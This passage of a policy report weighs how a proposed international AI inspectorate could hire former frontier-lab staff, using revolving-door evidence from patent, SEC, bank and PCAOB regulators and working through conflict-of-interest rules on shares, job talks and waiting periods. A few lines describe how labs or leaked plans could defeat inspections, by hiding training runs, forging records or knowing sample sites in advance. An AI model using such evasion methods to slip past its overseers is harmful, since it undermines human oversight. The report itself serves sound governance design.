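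This result and the finding that departing SEC lawyers were tough could both be true. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured the amount of enforcement that lawyers started, while deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed cases already in court. A lawyer could start less enforcement but press existing cases harder.

Bank supervision offers weaker evidence, because the main study tracks worker flows rather than individual decisions. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people both joined and left US bank regulators in periods of intense enforcement. They think this fits the human-capital account better than the idea that regulators trade favours for jobs. The same research shows that keeping staff has become harder. Of those who started in bank regulation in 1988, 88% were still there three years later, compared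 with 64% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

### Audit inspectors who joined the firms they inspected

The closest parallel to an AI inspectorate may be the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms. Only six firms are large enough to need yearly inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). A PCAOB inspector who wants to join a big firm therefore has about as few choices as an AI inspector who wants to join a frontier lab.

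UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* describes a study in which accounting researchers Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera identified 104 people who moved from inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB to senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms. Firms typically hired one such person in the 18 months after an inspection, but those with unusually bad results hired about two. Firms' inspection results tended to improve the year after the hire. The researchers think the new staff mostly taught firms how to do better audits, because stolen inspection plans would probably have improved results sooner.

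Inspectors may create demand for their own services by being strict. Firms that hire them may get better inspection results because they follow the rules more closely, or because they have learned what inspectors look for. A former AI inspector who knows which checks are weak could help a lab comply with an agreement or hide a training run.

The audit firm KPMG obtained stolen inspection plans after recruiting a PCAOB supervisor, Brian Sweet. It hired him after inspectors had found fault with nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), Sweet allegedly downloaded confidential material before he left and kept getting more from an inspector, Cynthia Holder, who later joined him at KPMG. A third PCAOB employee allegedly leaked plans while seeking a job there. KPMG staff reviewed their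 audit paperwork for at least seven banks they expected the PCAOB to check. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty over the stolen information and cheating in internal exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

The same kind of leak would ruin an AI inspection, because a random sample of servers is useless if the lab knows in advance which ones the inspectors will check. Inspectors can guard against this by drawing the sample on site, but a former colleague who now works at the lab would still know their general methods.

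Over time, every lab would probably employ several former inspectors. If the inspectorate had 30 machine-learning engineers who stayed five years on average, 60 would leave in a decade. If half of them joined one of five labs, each lab would hire six on average. The KPMG scheme allegedly involved only three people from the PCAOB.

Former officials can also use their contacts. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers to answer the agency's questions had about 32% lower odds of having to amend their filings than companies that used other lawyers. The difference came from lawyers who had left the SEC recently, which suggests that the advantage fades as their former colleagues move on.

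### Which account fits an AI inspectorate

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) sensibly points out that the effects differ between agencies. The table compares conditions in an AI inspectorate with those that seem to have mattered elsewhere. The studies didn't test each condition separately, so the middle column is partly a judgement.

| Condition | What it encourages | In an AI inspectorate |
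| --- | --- | --- |
| One person decides and colleagues rarely recheck the decision | Favouritism | Likely if each team has one machine-learning engineer |
| The official regulates most of their possible employers | Favouritism | Yes, for engineers who want to work at frontier labs |
| A move brings a large pay rise | Whichever incentive is already stronger | Yes |
| Later events show who judged well | Effort | Seldom |
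| Employers want technical skill more than contacts | Effort | Yes for engineers, less so for managers |

Patent examiners have a lot of discretion because busy supervisors approve most of their decisions with little scrutiny. If an AI inspection team has only one machine-learning engineer, that person effectively decides alone whether a training record is sound. Kalmenovitz and colleagues likewise found the strongest response to the revolving door in agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected officials and frequent contact with high-paying industries. An effective inspectorate would probably have all three, including little supervision by elected officials, since its founders would try to protect it from political interference.

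The pay rise would be much larger than in most of these studies. An examiner who earns $75,000 to $104,000 can expect to start at $100,000 to $160,000 in private practice. An experienced inspector who became a senior engineer at OpenAI would go from about $150,000 a year after tax to $600,000, an extra $1.8 million over four years. If the inspector thinks that reporting a violation would reduce their chance of getting that job by ten percentage points, the report costs them $180,000 on average, more than a year's pay as an inspector.

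The Moody's analysts in Kempf's study had a reason to be accurate because Moody's corrected their mistakes and investors eventually learned which securities lost money. If an AI inspector wrongly clears a training run, there may never be a correction or loss that reveals the mistake. The lab would know that the inspector had missed something but would have little reason to tell anyone.

The human-capital account is still partly plausible, because labs would mainly want former inspectors to build models, whereas law firms hire patent examiners and SEC lawyers partly to deal with their old agency. An engineer who asks sharp questions about training code shows the skill that a lab needs. One who had caught a lab breaking the rules might even impress its rivals. On balance, though, an inspectorate should expect a pattern like the patent office's, with generally good work and occasional leniency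 towards likely employers.

### People who have moved between labs and government

Several people who built the national AI institutes had worked at frontier labs. Jade Leung joined the British government from OpenAI, and the Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in establishing the UK institute. Geoffrey Irving, one of the institute's senior scientists, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano of the US centre had worked at OpenAI earlier in his career. Collin Burns, who was briefly the choice for the centre's director in April 2026, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

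The best-documented moves from government to AI companies are by politicians and policy officials. Rishi Sunak, who launched the body that became the UK institute, now has roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. George Osborne, another former minister, works for OpenAI, and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, held a senior job at Meta until 2025. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* lists all three.

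The most systematic count comes from Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had found 98 senior Biden administration officials who went on to work in the AI industry by 3 August 2026. By 12 August the total was over 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Two of those at OpenAI came from the office that subsidised American chip factories. One of them, Benjamin Schwartz, led its national security division. People like him would be useful to an inspectorate that tracks chips.

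The count covers only moves from one administration into the AI industry. It defines that industry broadly enough to include some venture capital firms, and it doesn't give the number of officials who went elsewhere, so it can't show how common such moves are. Labs also recruit former Republican officials. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

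There seems to be no similar count of engineers who left a national AI institute for a lab. Data on policy officials who made this move are a poor substitute, because labs hire them largely for their knowledge of government. The institutes could provide the count with little effort by publishing each year how many technical staff left and what kind of employer they joined.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

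The British government faced such a conflict of interest in 2026, when Matt Clifford accepted a job at Anthropic managing its relations with governments outside North America. Clifford had helped create the Frontier AI Taskforce and advised the prime minister on AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science with public money, and planned to keep that post while working for Anthropic.

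Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that he could stay if he stepped aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and didn't use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer. Anthropic said that Clifford took no part in commercial talks between the two and had no access to them, according to The Next Web.

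The arrangement became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September. Onwurah said questions remained, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported.

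Clifford said the Secretary of State had asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and McDonald agreed. During that time, ARIA could not form new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks. McDonald defended these safeguards and ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts of interest, but he didn't say whether recusal is sometimes not enough.

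Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and the stakes were lower than they would be at an inspectorate, because ARIA funds research and doesn't inspect labs. Even so, the arrangement that officials had accepted in August lasted only five days under public attention. An inspectorate would face much harsher critics, including governments looking for a reason to reject its findings.

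### Staff lent by companies

A company can also lend its employees to a public body. The US government's Tech Force, launched in December 2025, is meant to bring in 1,000 engineers and other specialists in collaboration with companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. According to Fortune (2026), these companies can nominate their own employees. After two years, members can apply for jobs at the companies, which have promised to consider them.

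An inspector on loan from a lab would have a much stronger conflict of interest than one who might later apply to work there. Patent examiners had to guess which firms would be hiring, but an engineer on loan knows who their next employer is and may still be receiving its salary and shares. Loans would appeal to an inspectorate with a small budget because they would remove the pay gap.

Engineers on loan from AI labs could inspect very little. If five labs each lent two engineers, none of the ten could credibly check their own employer, and every other lab would object to a competitor reading its training code. They would be more useful in training new inspectors, where they could play the company's engineers in mock inspections and forge AI training records for recruits to detect. The inspectorate would have to assume that the engineers' employers would learn everything they saw, so the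 engineers shouldn't help design its monitors or choose which sites to visit.

### When a lab is close to a government

National regulators mostly worry that a former lab employee will stay loyal to the company. In an international inspectorate, that person can also appear loyal to the lab's home country, even if they aren't a citizen of it.

If a Canadian who used to work at OpenAI inspected a Chinese data centre, China could object that the inspector had worked for a commercial rival and an American military supplier. OpenAI took over Anthropic's role at the US Defense Department in early 2026, after the dispute about unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). The agreement covers the military's classified systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has urged the government to buy between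 1% and 5% of the company, according to the Revolving Door Project. Balancing nationalities across the staff wouldn't answer China's objection. American officials would probably have similar doubts about a former engineer from a large Chinese lab.

A lab can also be on bad terms with its own government. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration by hiring several former Biden staff. The White House might therefore trust a former Anthropic engineer less than a foreigner who had never worked at a lab. These relationships can change within months, so an inspector who seemed neutral when hired might not seem neutral two years later.

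This concern also arises in smaller countries. In an opinion piece, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy*, Darling (2026) complained that British start-ups would now have to compete with a well-connected lobbyist who had been supposed to champion them against American companies. The piece shows how quickly people can treat a change of employer as a change of national allegiance.

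Suspicions about inspectors' loyalty can lead to an inspectorate losing access, as happened to UNSCOM in Iraq. To reduce this risk, the inspectorate could pair a former employee of an American lab with a specialist from another country whenever it checks a major training run, and have both sign the technical findings. This would also help limit ordinary favouritism, because neither could clear a lab alone. But those visits would need twice as many machine-learning engineers.

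### The case for lab veterans

Despite these problems, the inspectorate should recruit people from labs. They know things that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as how fast a large training run normally goes, which irregularities are innocent, and where an engineer would hide extra work. Someone who has spent months fixing failed runs may notice within an hour that a log is too tidy, which a person who learned from published papers might never notice.

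Inspectors without lab experience can also be captured. If they can't interpret a company's code, they have to ask its engineers to explain it, and a dishonest company could mislead them without offering anyone a job. Excluding former lab staff to protect the inspectorate's independence could therefore make it more dependent on the labs.

The limited evidence on people who come from industry does not suggest that they are generally lenient. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had previously worked at private law firms and their colleagues. However, the sample could easily miss a modest effect, and a former law firm employee has weaker ties to the accused company than a former lab employee would have to the lab.

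Letting people return to industry also helps with recruitment. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that regulators may accept lower salaries because they expect well-paid jobs later. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found some of the strongest evidence of favouritism, warn that restricting later jobs could put off talented applicants and reduce the effort of those who do join. A 30-year-old engineer might happily spend three years at the inspectorate, but few would do so if it ended their career at the labs.

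Some lab veterans would also have less to gain from pleasing a lab than other inspectors would. Someone who has made several million dollars selling company shares and chosen to leave is harder to tempt with another lab job than a 28-year-old with student debt. An inspectorate worried about favouritism should therefore examine its young engineers' career plans at least as closely as its older engineers' past employers.

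## Conflict-of-interest rules for former lab staff

An inspectorate that hires people from frontier labs should make them sell their shares in AI companies, because no other rule removes the conflict of interest those shares create. Its other rules can be less strict. It could let former lab staff inspect their old employer's rivals from the start, but require them to wait two years before inspecting the old employer and to take a year's paid leave before returning to any lab. If it also barred them from inspecting rivals, it could be unable to use two-thirds of its machine-learning engineers for the work it hired them to do.

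### Shares in AI companies

Under US law, a federal official commits a crime by working on a case that could affect their own or their spouse's finances. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five if the breach was wilful. The official can avoid the conflict by stepping aside from the case, selling the shares that create it, or getting a waiver. Officials may own up to $15,000 of a company's publicly traded shares and still work on its case, but this exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies.

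The European Union's Staff Regulations bar officials from owning a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake's "kind or magnitude" might impair their independence, but they set no numerical limit. Candidates declare possible conflicts on a form, which the institution must consider before hiring them.

Recusal works badly when an inspector owns shares in a frontier lab. Suppose an engineer on the inspectorate owns shares in lab A and recuses herself from inspecting it. If she finds a violation at lab B, B may have to stop a training run, and her shares in A may rise. Because so few labs compete, a stake in one gives her an interest in the inspection of all of them. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal. Her question was about Matt Clifford's two jobs, but shares in a frontier lab are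 a clearer example of such a conflict.

Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and it helps only if the right people have to disclose. Zhang and Inomata found in 2012 that the IAEA required yearly declarations from its senior managers and from designated staff in areas such as finance, purchasing and law. Most inspectors didn't have to file one, because they were too junior and did other kinds of work. That may not matter much for nuclear inspectors, but an AI engineer could own shares worth millions of dollars in a company they inspect.

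Three human-resources staff gave the IAEA's ethics advice on top of their normal jobs. An employee who wanted ethics advice about a human-resources decision therefore had to ask human resources, and nobody gave the agency's board a yearly summary of ethics cases. Zhang and Inomata recommended that the director general consider a separate ethics office, or use another Vienna-based UN body's office, and report to the board by the end of 2014. An AI inspectorate should have, from the start, a full-time ethics officer who doesn't work for human resources and understands how labs pay people in shares.

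### When nobody can buy the shares

An engineer can sell shares in Google's parent company within minutes, but a recruit who agreed to sell all their shares in a private lab might need a year. The lab usually has to approve the buyer, and most employees have to wait until it organises a sale. Even after a lab lists on the stock market, employees typically have to wait about six months to sell.

A blind trust wouldn't solve this problem. The owner hands their investments to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling them what the trust holds. This works for a mixture of shares that the trustee can trade. But if the trust holds only one lab's shares and the trustee can't sell them, the owner knows what is in it. US rules therefore treat the original shares as a conflict until the trustee has disposed of them.

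A forced sale can also bring a large tax bill. Under *26 U.S.C. § 1043* (Counsel Stack), US federal officials can postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds in permitted investments, such as diversified funds, within 60 days. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists attracting and keeping well-qualified staff as one reason for allowing this.

According to the regulation published by CustomsMobile, officials can defer the tax only if they get a certificate before they sell, and they can't defer it on gains that count as ordinary income. In one of the regulation's examples, an official has to sell shares that he got by exercising an employer's options, but he can't get a certificate because the gain is ordinary income. Many lab employees would have the same problem with some of their shares.

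An international inspector couldn't normally use the deferral, because it covers only US executive-branch staff and federal judges. An American on loan from a federal agency might qualify if US rules required the sale, which would give Americans a reason to prefer a loan to a permanent post. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid this by offering all inspectors a similar deferral.

The treaty could also require labs to buy back a recruit's vested shares within 60 days, at the price of the company's latest share sale. If 20 recruits each had $4 million in vested shares, the labs would pay $80 million in total, less than 1% of the $14 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have already cashed out. Until the sale went through, the recruit could build verification tools or take the training course, but not inspect a lab.

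### Unvested shares and a job to return to

Most employees lose their unvested shares when they resign. A lab could instead give an engineer unpaid leave and keep the shares for her return. She would lose nothing by joining the inspectorate, but her old job and perhaps millions of dollars would depend on the goodwill of a company it inspects. US law treats an agreement about a future job as a financial interest, so an official has to step aside from cases affecting that employer. An inspectorate should go further and require recruits to resign with no right of return.

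A lab could let a departing employee keep her shares as a leaving gift. Under US ethics rules, an official who gets a leaving payment of more than $10,000 from an old employer must stay out of cases involving that employer for two years, unless the payment was part of its normal pay scheme. Two years seems too short for a gift of several million dollars.

If a treaty required every lab to release the shares of any employee who joined the inspectorate, recruits would owe no lab a favour, and the biggest financial obstacle to joining would be gone. But some people might join just to collect their shares, so the inspectorate would have to require a period of service first, perhaps three years. Labs would also object to paying for their own inspectors, and recruits would keep a financial stake in their old lab until they received and sold the shares. A fixed cash payment would remove that stake.

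Engineers on fixed contracts will eventually look for other jobs. A complete ban on job talks would force them to leave before they could look, and it wouldn't stop them from hoping for an offer. US officials who file public financial disclosures must report negotiations with a future employer within three working days of starting them. The inspectorate could copy that rule and keep engineers away from any lab they are negotiating with. An engineer in talks with three of five labs could then inspect only two, so it would be sensible to move engineers to tool-building for their last few months.

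### Former colleagues and exit agreements

US officials normally have to stay out of cases involving a company they worked for in the past year. EU officials have to report any personal interest that could impair their independence, which could include a friendship. Because people move between labs, a researcher's old manager may now run training at a rival, and recusing her from cases involving her old company wouldn't stop her from inspecting that manager's work.

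The inspectorate could ask recruits to list the people they worked with closely in the past five years, and it could check the list before each visit. A recruit shouldn't interview anyone on her list or judge that person's code. The same applies to a manager she fell out with, because the lab could use the quarrel to dismiss her findings.

Exit agreements can threaten an inspector's impartiality more directly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and under its documents, those who refused could lose their vested shares. After journalists reported this, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. An inspector under such an agreement could risk her savings by writing an unfavourable report. The inspectorate should therefore read every candidate's exit agreements before hiring them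 and get a written release for official work.

Confidentiality agreements are harder to deal with because companies have good reasons for them. A former employee may know where her old lab would hide extra computing power, but the lab could sue her for revealing how she knows. US law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect disclosures to officials of an international body. A treaty would need to extend the protection to cover them, or the inspectorate's staff couldn't safely use the knowledge they were hired for.

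### Taking rivals' secrets to a new job

An inspector who has read four labs' training code could save a fifth lab a lot of work by sharing what they learned. Existing rules deal with this risk in very different ways.

| Who | Restriction after leaving | Period | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal staff | Contacting the government for someone else about their old cases | Permanent for cases they worked on; two years for cases under their responsibility in their final year | Up to a year in prison, or five if wilful |
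| Senior US bank examiners | Working for a bank they were responsible for examining | One year | Fine of up to $250,000, ban from banking of up to five years, or both |
| UK civil servants | Jobs that create a conflict | One year; two for senior staff | Mostly bad publicity |
| EU officials | Jobs related to their last three years' work | Two years | Disciplinary action, which can affect pensions |
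| OPCW staff | Revealing confidential information | Five years | Disciplinary action, and possible loss of immunity |

Ordinary US post-employment rules would let an inspector train models for a lab the day after leaving, as long as she didn't lobby the government on its behalf. Senior staff also can't contact their old agency on an employer's behalf for a year, but they can work for that employer. The rule for bank examiners is a better model because it delays the job itself, but it covers only banks the examiner was responsible for. Under a similar rule, a former OpenAI engineer who had inspected every lab except OpenAI could return there immediately with its rivals' secrets.

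The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, cover civil servants who leave for outside jobs. They must apply for permission if they have seen commercially sensitive information about a new employer's competitors. An engineer who tested OpenAI's models at the UK's AI Security Institute would probably have to apply before joining Anthropic. The department can approve the job, impose a waiting period or keep the person away from some of the new employer's work. If it imposes a waiting period, it should look for another post for the person before it considers paying them. Only permanent secretaries, the most senior officials, have a standard minimum wait, which is three months.

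Britain's Business Appointment Rules are weak because breaking them has few consequences. The Ethics and Integrity Commission heard evidence that the rules couldn't be legally enforced without criminal penalties (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). In July the Commission recommended that the government consider sanctions against employers as well as individuals, but warned that harsh rules could put talented people off public service.

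In *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*, introduced by Geoghegan (2026), the Labour MP Phil Brickell complained that the government hadn't responded by 24 November. A separate review of the rules for civil servants, due to finish by autumn, covered whether contracts could help enforce them, according to Markson (2026) in *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*. Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba* reports that the last chair of the committee that used to vet senior appointments wanted the rules to suit short-term specialists better.

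Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires former officials to report any new job to their institution for two years after leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could harm the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution doesn't answer within 30 working days, the official can take the job. The institution also normally bans former senior officials from lobbying their old colleagues for 12 months after leaving.

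EU institutions seldom use their power to refuse staff permission to take other jobs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Epic fail of EU institutions in implementation of conflict of interest rules* (2020). The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and a low refusal rate could partly mean that staff don't apply for jobs they expect the institution to refuse. But the EU's ombudsman also wanted the Commission to be firmer with senior staff. Among other things, she suggested faster decisions so that missed deadlines didn't lead to automatic approval, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

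Institutions can't refuse everyone, because people have a right to work. The European Ombudsman says restrictions must be necessary and proportionate. Under a 2018 European Commission decision (available from Europe's Rail, an EU research body), officials must decide quickly for the same reason. The pace of change in AI gives some support for a one-year wait, because much of what an inspector learned would be out of date by then. A lifetime ban would be hard to justify.

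### Who can enforce a waiting period

An international body has little power over former staff who have returned to their home countries. EU institutions can discipline former officials and temporarily withhold part of their pension. But EU officials generally need ten years' service to get a retirement pension before pension age, and the AI Office's new specialists can stay for only six, so the threat would mean little to a 35-year-old engineer.

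The inspectorate could put the waiting period in its employment contracts, pay the engineer during the wait, and stop paying if she joined a lab early. But a lab could easily make up the lost pay, and California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a job. Britain's government also has difficulty finding something to withhold. Its 2025 reform added a penalty for former ministers, who may have to repay their severance pay, according to the government's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to drive up standards across the public sector*, but an engineer who resigns may not have any severance pay to return.

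National governments could enforce the waiting period if the treaty required them to make it law. A US court could then fine an inspector who broke it after going home to California, or order her to stop work. But a government that wanted its own labs to have foreign companies' secrets might choose not to enforce it. The inspectorate could report the breach to other member states, but couldn't make that government prosecute.

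It would therefore be best to put the main penalty on the labs. There are only a handful of them, they already have to let inspectors in, and their engineers' names often appear on papers and online profiles. The treaty could forbid a lab to employ former inspectors for 12 months after they leave the inspectorate, and suspend approval for its next large training run if it did. The lab would lose far more from the suspension than it would gain from the hire. A lab could still pay someone secretly or through another company, so the inspectorate would need whistleblowers too.

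### A researcher with $10 million in shares

In a hypothetical case, a researcher in California wants to leave lab A and join the inspectorate for three years. She has $4 million in vested shares, which were worth $1 million when she received them, and $6 million in unvested shares. There are four other frontier labs, B to E. At the inspectorate she would take home about $220,000 a year, including a $70,000 supplement.

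She loses the $6 million in shares when she resigns. Conflict-of-interest rules don't cause this loss, since she would also lose the shares if she left to teach at a university. But a ban on unpaid leave from lab A would remove one way for her to keep them.

If she sells the vested shares, she makes a taxable gain of $3 million and pays about $1.1 million in federal and state tax. She would probably have paid most of this eventually. If she would otherwise have sold three years later, paying early costs her about $150,000 at 5% interest. If lab A won't arrange a sale and an outside buyer demands a 20% discount, she also loses $800,000 before tax.

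| Rule | Cost to her | Labs she may inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare the shares and keep them | Nothing | All five |
| Keep the shares and step aside from A | Nothing | B to E |
| Sell the shares and avoid A for two years | About $150,000, if she gets the full price | B to E at first, then all five |
| Sell the shares and avoid all labs for two years | The same | None at first, then all five |
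| Wait a year on full pay before joining a lab | About $380,000 | No effect |

If she kept the shares and reported a violation that cut lab A's value by 10%, she would lose $400,000, almost two years' take-home pay. The last row assumes that after her service she could earn as much as a senior OpenAI engineer, $600,000 a year after tax.

Selling her shares and waiting a year would together cost her about $530,000, less than a tenth of the $6 million she gives up by resigning. Someone prepared to lose that much is unlikely to refuse the job over a sensible rule on selling shares, but she might well refuse if she couldn't inspect a lab until her third year.

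### How few inspectors a strict rule leaves

Suppose the inspectorate has 30 machine-learning engineers. Twenty are new recruits from the five labs, four from each, and the other ten have never worked at one.

If the rule bars people only from inspecting their own former employers, 26 engineers can inspect each lab. If each of the 20 former lab staff has worked at two labs, as Geoffrey Irving and Collin Burns had, the number falls to 22. Even if 12 of the 20 came from the same lab, 18 engineers could still inspect it. These numbers are manageable, though the ethics officer would need to check every team.

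If the inspectorate also bars people from inspecting their former employer's rivals, only ten of its machine-learning engineers can inspect any lab, and none of them has worked at one. Visiting 86 sites four times a year, with one engineer on each five-day visit, takes 1,720 engineer-days. Ten engineers who each travel 100 days a year can cover 1,000 of those, or 58%. The inspectorate would have to leave many visits without a machine-learning engineer, or hire seven or eight more who had never worked at a frontier lab.

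A two-year limit on the bar would not help a new inspectorate in its first two years, because it would hire nearly everyone at once. It would have only the same ten engineers, just when it had to inspect every site for the first time. The limit would help later, once engineers were joining at different times. If they stayed five years on average, about eight of the 20 would be waiting out the bar at any moment, which would leave 22 available.

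The problem could be worse for hardware-security experts. If the inspectorate had ten and five had worked for Nvidia, barring those five from examining the company's chips would leave only five people to cover most of the world's AI data centres. It would be better to let the former employees examine the chips, each paired with someone who had never worked for the company.

### A strict and a lenient package

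The table compares two extreme packages with a middle one, for the same researcher and 30 engineers. The costs exclude her unvested shares.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vested shares | Declare them | Sell before inspecting | Sell before starting work |
| Former employer | Avoid for one year | Avoid for two years | Never inspect |
| Its rivals | No limit | A second engineer must sign findings | Avoid for two years |
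| Job talks | Report them | Report within three days and step aside | None while employed |
| After leaving | Keep secrets | One year's paid leave before joining a lab | Two unpaid years before joining a lab |
| Engineers available for each lab in the first year | 26 | 26 | 10 |
| Cost to the researcher | Nothing | About $530,000 | Up to $1.35 million |

The lenient package would make recruitment easiest, but a government that disliked a finding could easily dismiss it by pointing to the inspector's shares. A lab could also hire an inspector the day after she read its rival's code. The strict package would be easier to defend in public, but people may not apply if they would be barred from looking for a job and then from taking one for two years. The strict package would also make the inspectorate more dependent on labs' explanations.

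The middle package is probably the best of the three. If six engineers left each year and all of them wanted to join labs, a year's paid leave for them would cost about $1.5 million in total, including pension contributions and a $70,000 supplement per engineer. The second signature would be more expensive because of the engineers' time it would require. If every visit needed two machine-learning engineers, the 86 sites would take 3,440 engineer-days a year, which is more than 30 engineers could provide. The inspectorate could save time by having the second engineer review most records from headquarters and travel only for large training runs.
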